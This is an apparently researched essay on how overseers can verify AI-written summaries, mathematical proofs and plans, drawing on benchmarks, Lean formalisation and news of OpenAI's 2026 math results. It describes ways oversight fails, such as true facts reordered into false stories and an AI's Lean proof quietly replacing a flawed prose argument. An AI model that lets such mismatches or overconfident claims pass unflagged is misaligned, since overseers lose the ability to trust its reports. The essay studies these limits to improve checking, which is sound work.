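Suppose an AI system has condensed a 300-page report on railway safety into 40 claims. Before approving the summary, an overseer must check whether the report supports each claim, whether the claims fit together, whether anything important is missing, and whether the emphasis is fair.

If a summary makes 40 claims and cites a page for each, checking them against the report takes 40 look-ups. Checking the claims against each other takes 780 comparisons, one for each pair. To find omissions, someone has to read the whole report, because nothing in the summary shows what was left out.

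| Question | 40 claims, 300 pages | 80 claims, 600 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Is each claim supported? | 40 look-ups | 80 look-ups |
| Do the claims fit together? | 780 pairs | 3,160 pairs |
| Is anything important missing? | 300 pages to read | 600 pages to read |
| Is the emphasis fair? | The same reading, plus a standard of fairness | The same |

The first check takes about 2 hours at three minutes per look-up, the second about 2 hours at ten seconds per pair, and the third about 10 hours at two minutes per page. When the report and the summary double in length, the first and third checks take twice as long and the second takes about four times as long, so none of the three grows exponentially. But these estimates assume that each pointer leads to everything the overseer needs, and that she can recognise an important page when she reads it.

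### Claims that need more than one passage

Most of the evidence on the first assumption comes from novels. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read new novels for pleasure. Five language models summarised 26 of these books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled each claim and quoted evidence from the book, which took about 11 hours for each book's five summaries. They rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, and between 69% and 78% of the other models' claims. Only five of the 130 summaries consisted entirely of faithful claims.

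The researchers then examined 205 unfaithful claims. The book directly contradicted 37% of them. For example, in one summary a woman has a brief affair with a doctor, but in the book they are married. Refuting another 50% required indirect reasoning, such as inferring from a character's behaviour that he was being protective and wasn't causing trouble.

Readers could quote evidence for all but 107 of the claims, but a quotation was often not enough for someone else to reach the same verdict. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the readers' quotations and asked it to find the unfaithful claims. It scored 0.26 on a scale where 1 means finding them all with no false alarms. Given the whole book, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58. One reader could tell at once whether a claim about the scars of colonialism was true, but had trouble finding a quotation that proved it. The overseer's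 40 look-ups may therefore each require reading a good deal of surrounding text.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) describes NoCha, a test made of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, most of them new. Readers of the novels wrote the pairs, each with one true claim and one false claim. A model is given the book with one claim at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly, so random guessing would score about 25%. For 121 of the pairs, annotators also recorded how much of the book a reader would need to judge the claims.

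| What settles the pair | Share of pairs | Accuracy across six commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12% | 59.8% |
| One continuous passage | 40% | 47.6% |
| The whole book | 48% | 41.6% |

The top row is based on only 15 pairs. People who had read the books labelled 97.4% of single claims correctly, though labelling a single claim is easier than labelling both claims in a pair correctly.

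Some of the models' errors came from the length of the text. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on the same claims about short stories twice, once with only the relevant story and once with the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus was up to 44.5 points less accurate with the collection, although the extra stories had no bearing on the claims.

A claim that can only be checked against the whole book may still have a short justification. One NoCha claim is that a character named Emily was pregnant with John's child. Flashbacks leave unclear which of two men was the father. The child grows up and has a daughter, Annie, and much later John tells Annie that he is her grandfather. Gemini Pro 1.5 rejected the claim because the book never names the father explicitly. A reader who kept a list of family relationships would need only a few lines of it to settle the question. Like the code review labels,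 the label "whole book" records where the evidence is but gives little indication of how many steps are needed to combine that evidence.

### Later benchmarks

In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether invented backstories for characters are consistent with the novels. They report that judging 88% of the 795 backstories, including all 434 consistent ones, requires evidence from more than one part of the book. To approve a consistent backstory, a reader must rule out a contradiction anywhere in the book, much as an overseer must rule out every crash before approving a program. Of the 361 backstories that contradict the book, 26% conflict with a single detail.

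The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 out of 100, compared with 81.7 for people on a sample of the items. The model answered from memory, without the book. When the researchers added 40 retrieved excerpts, its score fell to 60.7. The people knew the books well and could consult them, so the gap doesn't show how well a model would do after reading the whole text. The model's reasons were worse than its answers. On the sample that people judged, it gave the right answer 69% of the time on average over three runs, but even in its most accurate run it had sound reasons for a right answer only 43% of the time. For people, the figures were 82% and 79%.

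Other benchmarks test similar abilities. *NovelHopQA* (2025) has 4,000 questions that require linking several facts from long stretches of a novel. *SagaScale* (2026) uses full-length novels and also tests models that can search the book repeatedly before answering. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tests whether models can summarize the plot, describe the state of the fictional world and work out how much time has passed in the story. None of the seven frontier models it tested kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, or roughly 50,000 words.

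The scores above probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do, because the newest model they cover is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Yu and colleagues already described the public part of NoCha as largely conquered in 2025, although that part consists of classic novels that were probably in the models' training data.

### True facts arranged into a false story

Kim and colleagues used a version of atomic-fact checking, in which a checker splits a text into small facts, compares each with the source and reports the share that the source supports. FActScore, a well-known version from 2023, uses a language model as the checker. The method gives the overseer a list of specific errors and lets many people or models check facts at the same time. It treats the facts as independent of each other.

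Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, showed how true statements can be arranged to mislead a reader. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. A misleading version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Every statement in that version is true, but the reader blames the wrong person.

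The MontageLie test was built from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, the researchers shuffled them, and the model then wrote a smooth but false story in the new order. A checker's score is the chance that it ranks a correct summary above a false one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore got 50.5%, which is unsurprising because the false stories contain the same facts as the correct summaries. The same GPT-4o mini model got 64.2% when it judged each summary as a whole.

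Zheng and colleagues propose a fix, DoveScore, which checks the order of events as well as the facts. It separates events from descriptions that have no place in time, and checks each against the source. It then compares the order of the correct events implied by the summary with the order implied by the source, and counts how many pairs are reversed. The score for events is the share that are true, multiplied by the share of pairs in the right order. DoveScore got 65.3% on MontageLie, far better than FActScore but only about one point better than judging the whole text.

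One weakness of the formula is that it doesn't account for how much a change in order matters. A summary with ten true events has 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events still gives an event score of 98%, whether the swap makes a victim look like the instigator or only reverses breakfast and a phone call.

Checking the order of events adds little work. If a summary lists 40 events in the order they supposedly happened, the overseer can verify the order by checking that each event came before the next, which takes 39 checks instead of the 780 needed to compare every pair. DoveScore has its model, GPT-4o mini, sort the whole list at once, which takes less computation than comparing pairs. Zheng and colleagues say this sorting is the part that most needs improvement. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, so a stronger one might sort much better.

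A summary can mislead even when its claims are true and in the right order. Suppose the railway summary correctly says that the company cut inspections in March and that derailments doubled in April. This implies that the cuts caused the increase. But according to page 212, a new rule in April made the company count minor derailments that it had previously ignored. To catch the error, a checker has to treat the implied cause as a separate claim and look it up. With 40 claims, at most 780 pairs could imply such a link, and most will not, but it is difficult to notice what a reader will infer from two sentences that never mention a cause.

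### What a reader can tell from the summary alone

An overseer can check whether a summary's claims fit together without opening the document it summarises. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarise 100 new books in two ways: summarising sections of a book and merging the results, and going through the book in order while updating one running summary. Four proofreaders, who saw only the summaries, marked every confusing passage and wrote the question it raised, which took about half an hour per summary.

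They marked 353 passages in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. The most common problem was a person or thing introduced without explanation, such as a "mysterious man" whom the summary never identifies. Inconsistencies were rarer, at about one per 100 sentences. In one summary, a man officiates at his brother's wedding to a woman identified elsewhere as their mother. Each sentence makes sense alone, so a reader has to remember one while reading the other to notice the contradiction.

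Chang and colleagues then had a model check each sentence for the same kinds of error, with the full summary in view. Proofreaders who reviewed the results agreed with 78% of the model's marks and 80% of those made by other people. This is a good result for a check that covers the whole summary, though it measures how often the marks were valid and not how many errors were missed.

Coherence is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated summaries on five-point scales. Human-written summaries scored higher than models' on faithfulness and informativeness, but lower than GPT's and Claude's on coherence. Annotators also judged at least 94% of the false MontageLie stories they examined to be coherent.

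An overall impression can also hide local errors. Researchers usually define a faithful summary as one with no unsupported sentences, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people approve a summary if most of it is right. They had five language models judge each sentence in four collections of short summaries that people had already labelled as a whole. In two collections, the human labels correlated better with the average of the sentence verdicts than with whether every sentence was judged to be supported, for all five models. In the other two, this held for three of the five.

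Depending on the collection, 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator checked a sample of 78 rejected sentences against the sources and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The summaries averaged only two to eight sentences, so the problem may well be worse in a summary with 40 claims. An overseer who wants to know whether all 40 are supported should probably trust a check of each claim against the source more than her overall impression.

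### What disappears when summaries are merged

An early OpenAI project shows why omissions are harder to check in parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise the combined summaries, repeating this until one summary remained. People supervised each step by comparing the output with its direct input. They didn't have to read the book, which would have made each training example more than 50 times as expensive.

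Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, but their average rating was well below that of human-written summaries. Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for any individual step, because errors from each level accumulated.

Some errors came from missing context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, and the surrounding chapter shows that the request is for a dance. The model was given only a short section and described the request as a marriage proposal. A person who checked that step against the same section could easily have approved it.

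Other material was lost even though no single step was wrong. Wu and colleagues describe a theme, such as growing resentment, that is spread over many small details. Suppose each of 30 chapters contains one such detail, and each chapter summary has room for five points. If the detail always ranks eighth in importance, 30 reasonable decisions leave the theme out of the book's summary, and a supervisor checking each step would find nothing to correct.

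A running note would fix this, as it does for parity. Counting signs of resentment in every chapter takes 30 questions, and tracking 50 possible themes takes 1,500. But the reader has to know which themes to track. A mystery novel creates the same problem, because the importance of an early detail may not become clear until the last chapter. A second reading helps, since the reader then knows what to look for, and it only doubles the work.

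Models that could take in most or all of a book at once also left things out. Kim and colleagues' readers complained of omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, even though they rated 91% of its claims as faithful. They complained of omissions in 65% to 85% of the other models' summaries. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of summaries lacked key events. The omission figures come from free-form comments, so a reader who didn't mention an omission may not have thought of it.

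The amount of checking the railway report needs depends on what counts as an omission. If someone provides a list of 25 findings that any summary must include, the overseer only has to look for those 25 in the summary. If she wants to know whether any page changes the meaning of any claim, as page 212 did, she has 12,000 combinations of a page and a claim to check. At 15 seconds each, that would take a person 50 hours, though AI systems could share the work. If two pages might matter only when read together, she has 44,850 pairs of pages to check. These numbers are large but far from exponential.

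An overseer can check an omission much more easily once someone else has found it. If a critic says that page 212 undermines a claim in the summary, she can read that page in two minutes. Critics should be free to describe what is missing in their own words, unlike the experts in Ought's film review experiment, who could only quote. If the critics find nothing, the summary may still be incomplete.

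### Fair emphasis

There is no agreed check for fair emphasis. The simplest rule would give each topic the same share of the summary as it has of the report. If signalling faults take up 60 of the 300 pages, they would get 8 of the 40 claims. The overseer can easily check this by counting, but the rule would give a fatal design flaw described on one page only about an eighth of a claim.

She could also check whether the summary favours one part of the document. Kim and colleagues' readers found that at least 20% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus gave too much weight to the end of the book. She could detect such a pattern by noting the page each claim comes from during the same 40 look-ups. But the last chapter of a report often contains its conclusions, so a summary that draws heavily on it may be fair.

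Overall judgments of summaries have given mixed results. In Wu and colleagues' study, readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better. Chang and colleagues found that preferences between whole summaries were highly subjective and unrelated to the study's coherence score. Some annotators preferred the running summaries because they were more detailed, even though they were also more confusing. Neither study isolated emphasis, so agreement about emphasis could be higher or lower.

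How important a claim is depends on what the reader wants to do. A safety inspector and an investor could accept all 40 claims in a summary, agree that nothing essential is missing, and still disagree about how many claims should concern maintenance costs. That disagreement is about values, so reading the report more carefully won't settle it.

The overseer can make part of the judgment explicit by asking whoever commissioned the summary to state its purpose and rank the topics before reading it. Comparing the summary with that ranking then only requires counting. She can also ask people with opposing interests, such as the railway's managers and its unions, which points the summary plays down most. She can check their page references one at a time, but she still has to decide how much weight each complaint deserves.

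## Proof checking: machine verification and its record

A mathematical proof is the clearest example of something an overseer can check in parts. One such proof shows that no right-angled triangle with whole-number sides has two odd short sides. By Pythagoras's theorem, it is enough to show that when *a* and *b* are odd, *a*² + *b*² is never the square of a whole number.

| Line | Claim | Follows from |
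|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* is odd | Assumption |
| 2 | *b* is odd | Assumption |
| 3 | The square of any odd number is one more than a multiple of 4 | (2*k* + 1)² = 4(*k*² + *k*) + 1 |
| 4 | *a*² is one more than a multiple of 4 | Lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | *b*² is one more than a multiple of 4 | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 6 | *a*² + *b*² is two more than a multiple of 4 | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Every square is a multiple of 4 or one more than a multiple of 4 | Line 3, and (2*k*)² = 4*k*² |
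| 8 | *a*² + *b*² is not a square | Lines 6 and 7 |

The right-hand column gives the dependency graph. To check line 6, a reader needs only lines 4 and 5 and some arithmetic, and doesn't have to know that the proof is about triangles. The writer has already supplied every line, so the checker doesn't have to search for anything. A proof with a thousand times as many lines of similar size takes about a thousand times as long to check.

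Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs written in a formal language. They may use elaborate methods, including AI, to find a proof, but they pass every step to a kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules of inference. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has only about 400 lines of code. An overseer who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. She does have to make sure that the proof adds no axioms and never uses Lean's keyword "sorry", which marks a gap, but a computer can check that too.

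Debate works worst on long proofs, because one wrong line can invalidate the conclusion. A proof assistant's kernel makes long proofs usable because it almost never accepts an invalid step. Kernel bugs remain a risk, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists loopholes that developers can close only with stricter test software and patched versions of Lean.

### What happens without lemmas

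Line 3 is a lemma, an intermediate result that other lines can use. Without it, the writer would have to repeat the algebra for *a* and *b*. That would hardly matter here, but in 1979 the logicians Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov each showed that removing the lemmas from a proof can make it enormously longer.

Orevkov's example has two rules. Adding 2⁰ to a number gives the next number, and adding 2^*y* twice has the same effect as adding 2^(*y*+1) once. The task is to prove from these rules that you can reach a tower of 2s, such as 2^(2^(2^2)), which is 65,536. Without lemmas, the proof has to apply the first rule separately to every number below the tower's value. A tower of four 2s takes 65,536 applications, and for a tower of five, the number of applications has nearly 20,000 digits.

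A proof with lemmas can establish general facts about which numbers can serve as exponents, then use each fact to prove a stronger one. Making the tower of exponents one level taller therefore adds only a few lines. As a result, the gap in length between proofs with and without lemmas grows faster than 2^*n*, 2^(2^*n*) or any other tower of fixed height.

Logicians designed these examples to be extreme, and proofs of ordinary theorems may grow much less without their lemmas. Still, the result shows that checking line by line takes little work only if somebody has found good intermediate statements, which a kernel doesn't supply. This may help explain why Barnes and Christiano found it so hard to write out expert arguments for laypeople, who lack the expert's concepts.

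### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with Samuel Ferguson, of Johannes Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of text with large computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. They couldn't certify it because they couldn't check all the calculations, but the journal still published it.

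Hales then started the Flyspeck project to produce a proof that a machine could check in full. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017) describes the work, which lasted from 2003 to 2014. Verifying one group of inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The referees' overall impression turned out to be right, though one case is weak evidence of how far to trust such impressions. The team also formalised a reorganised version of the argument rather than the text the referees had read, so the machine confirmed the theorem without verifying every line of the original.

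### AI-written proofs

AI systems have since made formalisation much faster. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution. By October 2026, one AI system had formalised proofs of 40 of 50 theorems from the *Annals*, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026).

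As recently as 2025, people did most of the checking. An OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with prose proofs, which former medallists graded, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In early 2026 a group of mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished research problems. In the group's own test, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points that lie exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes how nine mathematicians verified the argument and rewrote it for human readers.

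OpenAI's next releases relied more on machine checking. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the model itself formalised the argument for each of ten results announced in August.

### The October 2026 release

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them after trying roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, from the project's own records, that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

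The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A sign error is about as local as a fault can be, and a kernel would have rejected the faulty step. thezvi (2026) points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

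Reports disagree about who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. If outside experts did find it, that would be better evidence that open publication leads to useful checking.

As of late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. This doesn't establish a low error rate, because experts haven't read all 722 manuscripts closely. *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist, looked at 30 in his field and found seven relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results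 without Lean proofs. Experts would have to check a random sample of these in full to give a useful estimate of their error rate.

Some manuscripts are too badly written for experts to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". An overseer can't tell whether that verdict deserves any weight without a formal proof or a specific, identified error.

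On October 26, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag had relied on this hypothesis to argue that no general method can handle Bayesian networks of unbounded width in polynomial time. If the disproof is correct, their theorem no longer supports that conclusion. Even then, the best algorithms for wide networks might still take far longer than polynomial time.

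OpenAI released its model's output for that result. The company also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, is mathematically sound, but it gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced before releasing it. Until then, nobody else can check any of the proof, even if each step could be checked separately.

### Grading proofs written in prose

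When a proof has no formal version, a person or a model has to judge it as prose. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this one step at a time. They collected 200 solutions to olympiad problems from three leading models and had experts label each of the 1,860 steps. The experts rejected 780. The labeling took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

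Each score below is the average of a model's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect items, so a model that accepts everything gets 50% on the first two tasks.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step | 86.5% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Judge the whole solution | 89.7% | 85.7% | 57.0% |
| Name the first wrong step | 70.6% | 52.5% | 49.4% |

Weaker models did badly because they accepted nearly everything. Llama's two reported scores for judging steps imply that it caught only about a tenth of the wrong ones. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and forgot one. A mid-sized model checking the solution approved the step, although the experts had marked it incomplete.

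The test depends partly on earlier steps, because the experts also rejected any step derived from an earlier mistake, so models had to keep track of previous errors. A kernel would check only whether a line follows from the lines it cites. When Pandit and colleagues let a small model think longer, it improved a lot, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick attempts barely helped. An overseer may therefore gain very little by replacing one careful check with many rushed ones.

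These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. A judge also needs less ability if it can compare a proof with a correct solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found, using 1,000 expert-graded olympiad proofs, that a model need not be strong to judge pass or fail against a reference solution. An overseer approving a new result has no reference solution to give the judge.

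Other studies show that human graders often disagree with each other:

- Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, put deliberate errors into 48 olympiad solutions. Two experts gave the same grade out of 7 in 58% of cases and were within one point in 85%. They agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models agreed with expert grades.
- *IMProofBench* (2025) had several mathematicians grade AI solutions to research-level questions. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was.

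Neither study directly measures the human error rate, because a disagreement shows only that at least one grader is wrong. *Hard2Verify* uses human labels as the standard, so human error there is zero by definition.

An overseer most needs to know what share of approved proofs are wrong. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a model judged each proof item eight times. People found substantive errors in 7.5% of the sampled items that passed all eight times, and in 30.2% of those that passed seven times. Errors were more common in *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses lemmas from recent research. Experts confirmed only 67% to 83% of the proofs that a model had accepted, depending on which model wrote them, though they reviewed just 44. A model's approval is therefore useful for deciding which proofs to read first, but it is much weaker evidence than a kernel's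 approval.

### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

A kernel can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. This makes the claim that *a* − *b* + *b* always equals *a* false, because 3 − 5 + 5 gives 5. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found several benchmark problems whose meaning had changed in this way. It also found statements with contradictory assumptions. No number can meet them, so a kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

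Several projects have looked for such faults in collections of formal statements.

| Collection | Who wrote or checked the statements | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems | Formalisers, before a later review | About 40% of statements contained an error |
| 50 theorems from the *Annals* | People formalised and reviewed all of them | AI audits found mistakes in 11 (22%) |
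| Formal Conjectures, 3,604 statements | An open project that accepts corrections | 511 fixes merged |
| 227 textbook statements | AI systems formalised them, and people audited some of the output | The human majority accepted at least 3 unfaithful versions |

The miniF2F figure comes from *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), and the last row comes from *Beyond Compilation* (2026). The 511 fixes don't give a fault rate, since one statement may need several fixes. The figure for the *Annals* theorems is probably the most informative for an overseer, because careful people had already reviewed those statements. Their review was a learned evaluation, and they missed mistakes in more than a fifth of the statements.

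The same audits found that seven of the published papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. So faults can also come from the original paper, before anyone starts formalising it.

Some of these faults can be checked locally. If a theorem assumes several things about a number, the overseer can ask for one number that satisfies them all, and a kernel can verify that it does. This rules out contradictory assumptions. She can also ask for proofs of simple facts that should hold if a definition is right. But she has to decide which facts to test, and a wrong definition might satisfy them all.

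The intended meaning of a problem may not even be settled, as with Erdős Problem 728. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists it among problems whose source text clearly isn't what the author meant, since it is trivial if taken literally. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an AI system first solved one version, but it wasn't clear whether that was the intended one. People on an online forum then agreed on which version counted as the problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro adapted its argument to fit. Lean could check a proof of either version, but not whether that version was the one Erdős intended.

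### When the paper and the formal proof differ

A correct formal statement still doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the correct value is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem was true, but anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the original proof would have accepted the wrong factorization.

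Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. The bound in one of the paper's lemmas uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, Hindustan Times reports.

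An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it has no reason to preserve the original argument, and may have to abandon that argument if it contains an error. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, and a person can often find out what a particular sentence means by asking its author.

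What the overseer has to check depends on what she is approving. If she only needs to know that the theorem is true, she can ignore the paper and examine the formal statement and the definitions it uses. If another project will rely on a lemma that appears only in the paper, she needs a separate check of that lemma.

### Whether the result matters

A kernel accepts trivial theorems as readily as important ones, and it doesn't check whether somebody has already proved them. Google researchers used AI to screen 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Erdős problems, and experts then evaluated the promising answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that this resolved 13, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. Another, Problem 397, was a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.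 Finding an earlier solution shows that a result isn't new, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is, because no search covers everything people have written.

Importance is harder to judge because it depends on what other mathematicians can do with a result. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". The rewriting would probably mean finding intermediate concepts that people can reuse in other proofs, though a kernel would accept the proof without them.

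## Strategic plans: simulations, planning benchmarks and executed plans

An overseer can check some plans almost as mechanically as a formal proof. Suppose a warehouse robot proposes 1,000 actions, and she knows exactly what each one requires and what it changes. For example, the robot needs the key to open the cold store, and no longer has the key after returning it. She starts with a list of facts, such as where the robot is and what it is carrying. For each action, she checks that its requirements are on the list, then updates the list. If the goal is on the list after the last action, the plan works.

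This takes 1,000 steps, or 2,000 for a plan twice as long, even though the actions depend on each other. If action 3 returns the key and action 740 opens the cold store, neither looks wrong by itself, but the list, like the running note in the parity example, records that the key is gone. The check still depends on the list being accurate. A real warehouse may differ from it, and in some systems tiny differences at the start grow until the predictions fail.

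### Plans that must follow a hierarchy of tasks

Sometimes the overseer also cares how the robot reaches its goal. She may give it a hierarchy of tasks that break down into smaller ones, often in several ways. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of an agent that can get to another floor by climbing the stairs or taking the elevator. To verify a plan, the overseer has to check whether some way of breaking down and ordering the tasks matches the robot's actions.

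This problem is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. It stays NP-hard even if no task needs breaking down further and the ordering rules form separate stars, each joining one central task to several others. Such a graph has a width of only 1, so large width cannot be the cause of the difficulty.

The difficulty comes from matching actions to tasks. Suppose 20 tasks each require the robot to scan a shelf, and the plan contains 20 scans without stating which scan belongs to which task. There are more than two billion billion ways to pair them, and the ordering rules may exclude most of these without making a valid one easy to find. If the robot labels each scan with its task, the overseer only has to check the labels and the ordering rules. She can avoid the search by refusing plans without labels.

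### The NK model

Nobody has a complete list of requirements and effects for a business strategy. Management researchers often study strategies with the NK model, a simulation borrowed from biology. In the model, a strategy consists of *N* yes-or-no decisions, and the payoff of each decision also depends on *K* of the others. The strategy's value is the average of the *N* payoffs.

If an airline has four decisions to make and *K* = 0, each decision's payoff depends only on that decision, so eight numbers are enough to calculate the payoff of every possible strategy.

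| Decision | Payoff if no | Payoff if yes |
|---|---|---|
| Fly only one type of aircraft | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Stop serving meals | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Use small airports | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sell tickets only online | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The airline should keep the meals and answer yes to everything else, which gives an average of 0.75. It can find this strategy by changing one decision at a time and keeping each change that helps. This takes at most four changes from any starting point.

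If *K* = 3, every payoff depends on all four decisions. Dropping meals might help on short flights from small airports but lose customers everywhere else. The simulation now draws 16 random payoffs for each decision, one for every combination of the four answers. Changing a single decision replaces all four payoffs, so knowing the value of one strategy doesn't help predict the value of the next.

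Changing one decision at a time no longer works well. Suppose the airline's current strategy is worth 0.62, and the four strategies that differ from it in one decision are worth 0.41, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.37. The current strategy is a local peak, meaning that no single change improves it, so the airline keeps it even though a strategy that differs in two decisions is worth 0.81. Before the values are known, each of the five strategies is equally likely to be the best, so every strategy has a one in five chance of being a peak. With 16 strategies, there are 3.2 peaks on average.

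| | *N* = 4, *K* = 0 | *N* = 4, *K* = 3 | *N* = 30, *K* = 0 | *N* = 30, *K* = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ups to score one strategy | 4 | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Numbers in the payoff tables | 8 | 64 | 60 | 32 billion |
| Average number of peaks | 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 35 million |

Scoring one known strategy takes *N* look-ups, no matter how much the decisions depend on each other. As with the program settings, the hard part is showing that no other strategy is better.

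A real overseer also doesn't have the payoff tables. If *K* = 0, an airline can learn what using small airports is worth by trying it, whatever its other choices are. If *K* = 29, the airline learns only what using them is worth in combination with its other 29 current choices.

A search can be easy with a large *K* or hard with a small one, because its difficulty also depends on which decisions share a payoff. If the 30 decisions are in a line and each payoff depends on that decision and the next two, variable elimination finds the best strategy with about 240 table entries. If each payoff depends on two decisions from anywhere in the strategy, the width can be much larger, which requires larger tables.

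### Why rivals fail to copy a strategy in plain view

*Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) uses a model of this kind to explain why some successful firms have no successful imitators, even though anyone can study what they do. An overseer who tries to reconstruct the case for an AI system's plan from its visible parts faces a similar problem.

Rivkin gave three reasons why complex strategies are hard to copy. Finding the best strategy is intractable when many decisions interact, so rivals have to use rules of thumb. Rivals that improve their own strategy one step at a time soon get stuck with a mediocre strategy that no single step improves. Rivals that try to copy the leader's entire strategy perform much worse if they make small mistakes.

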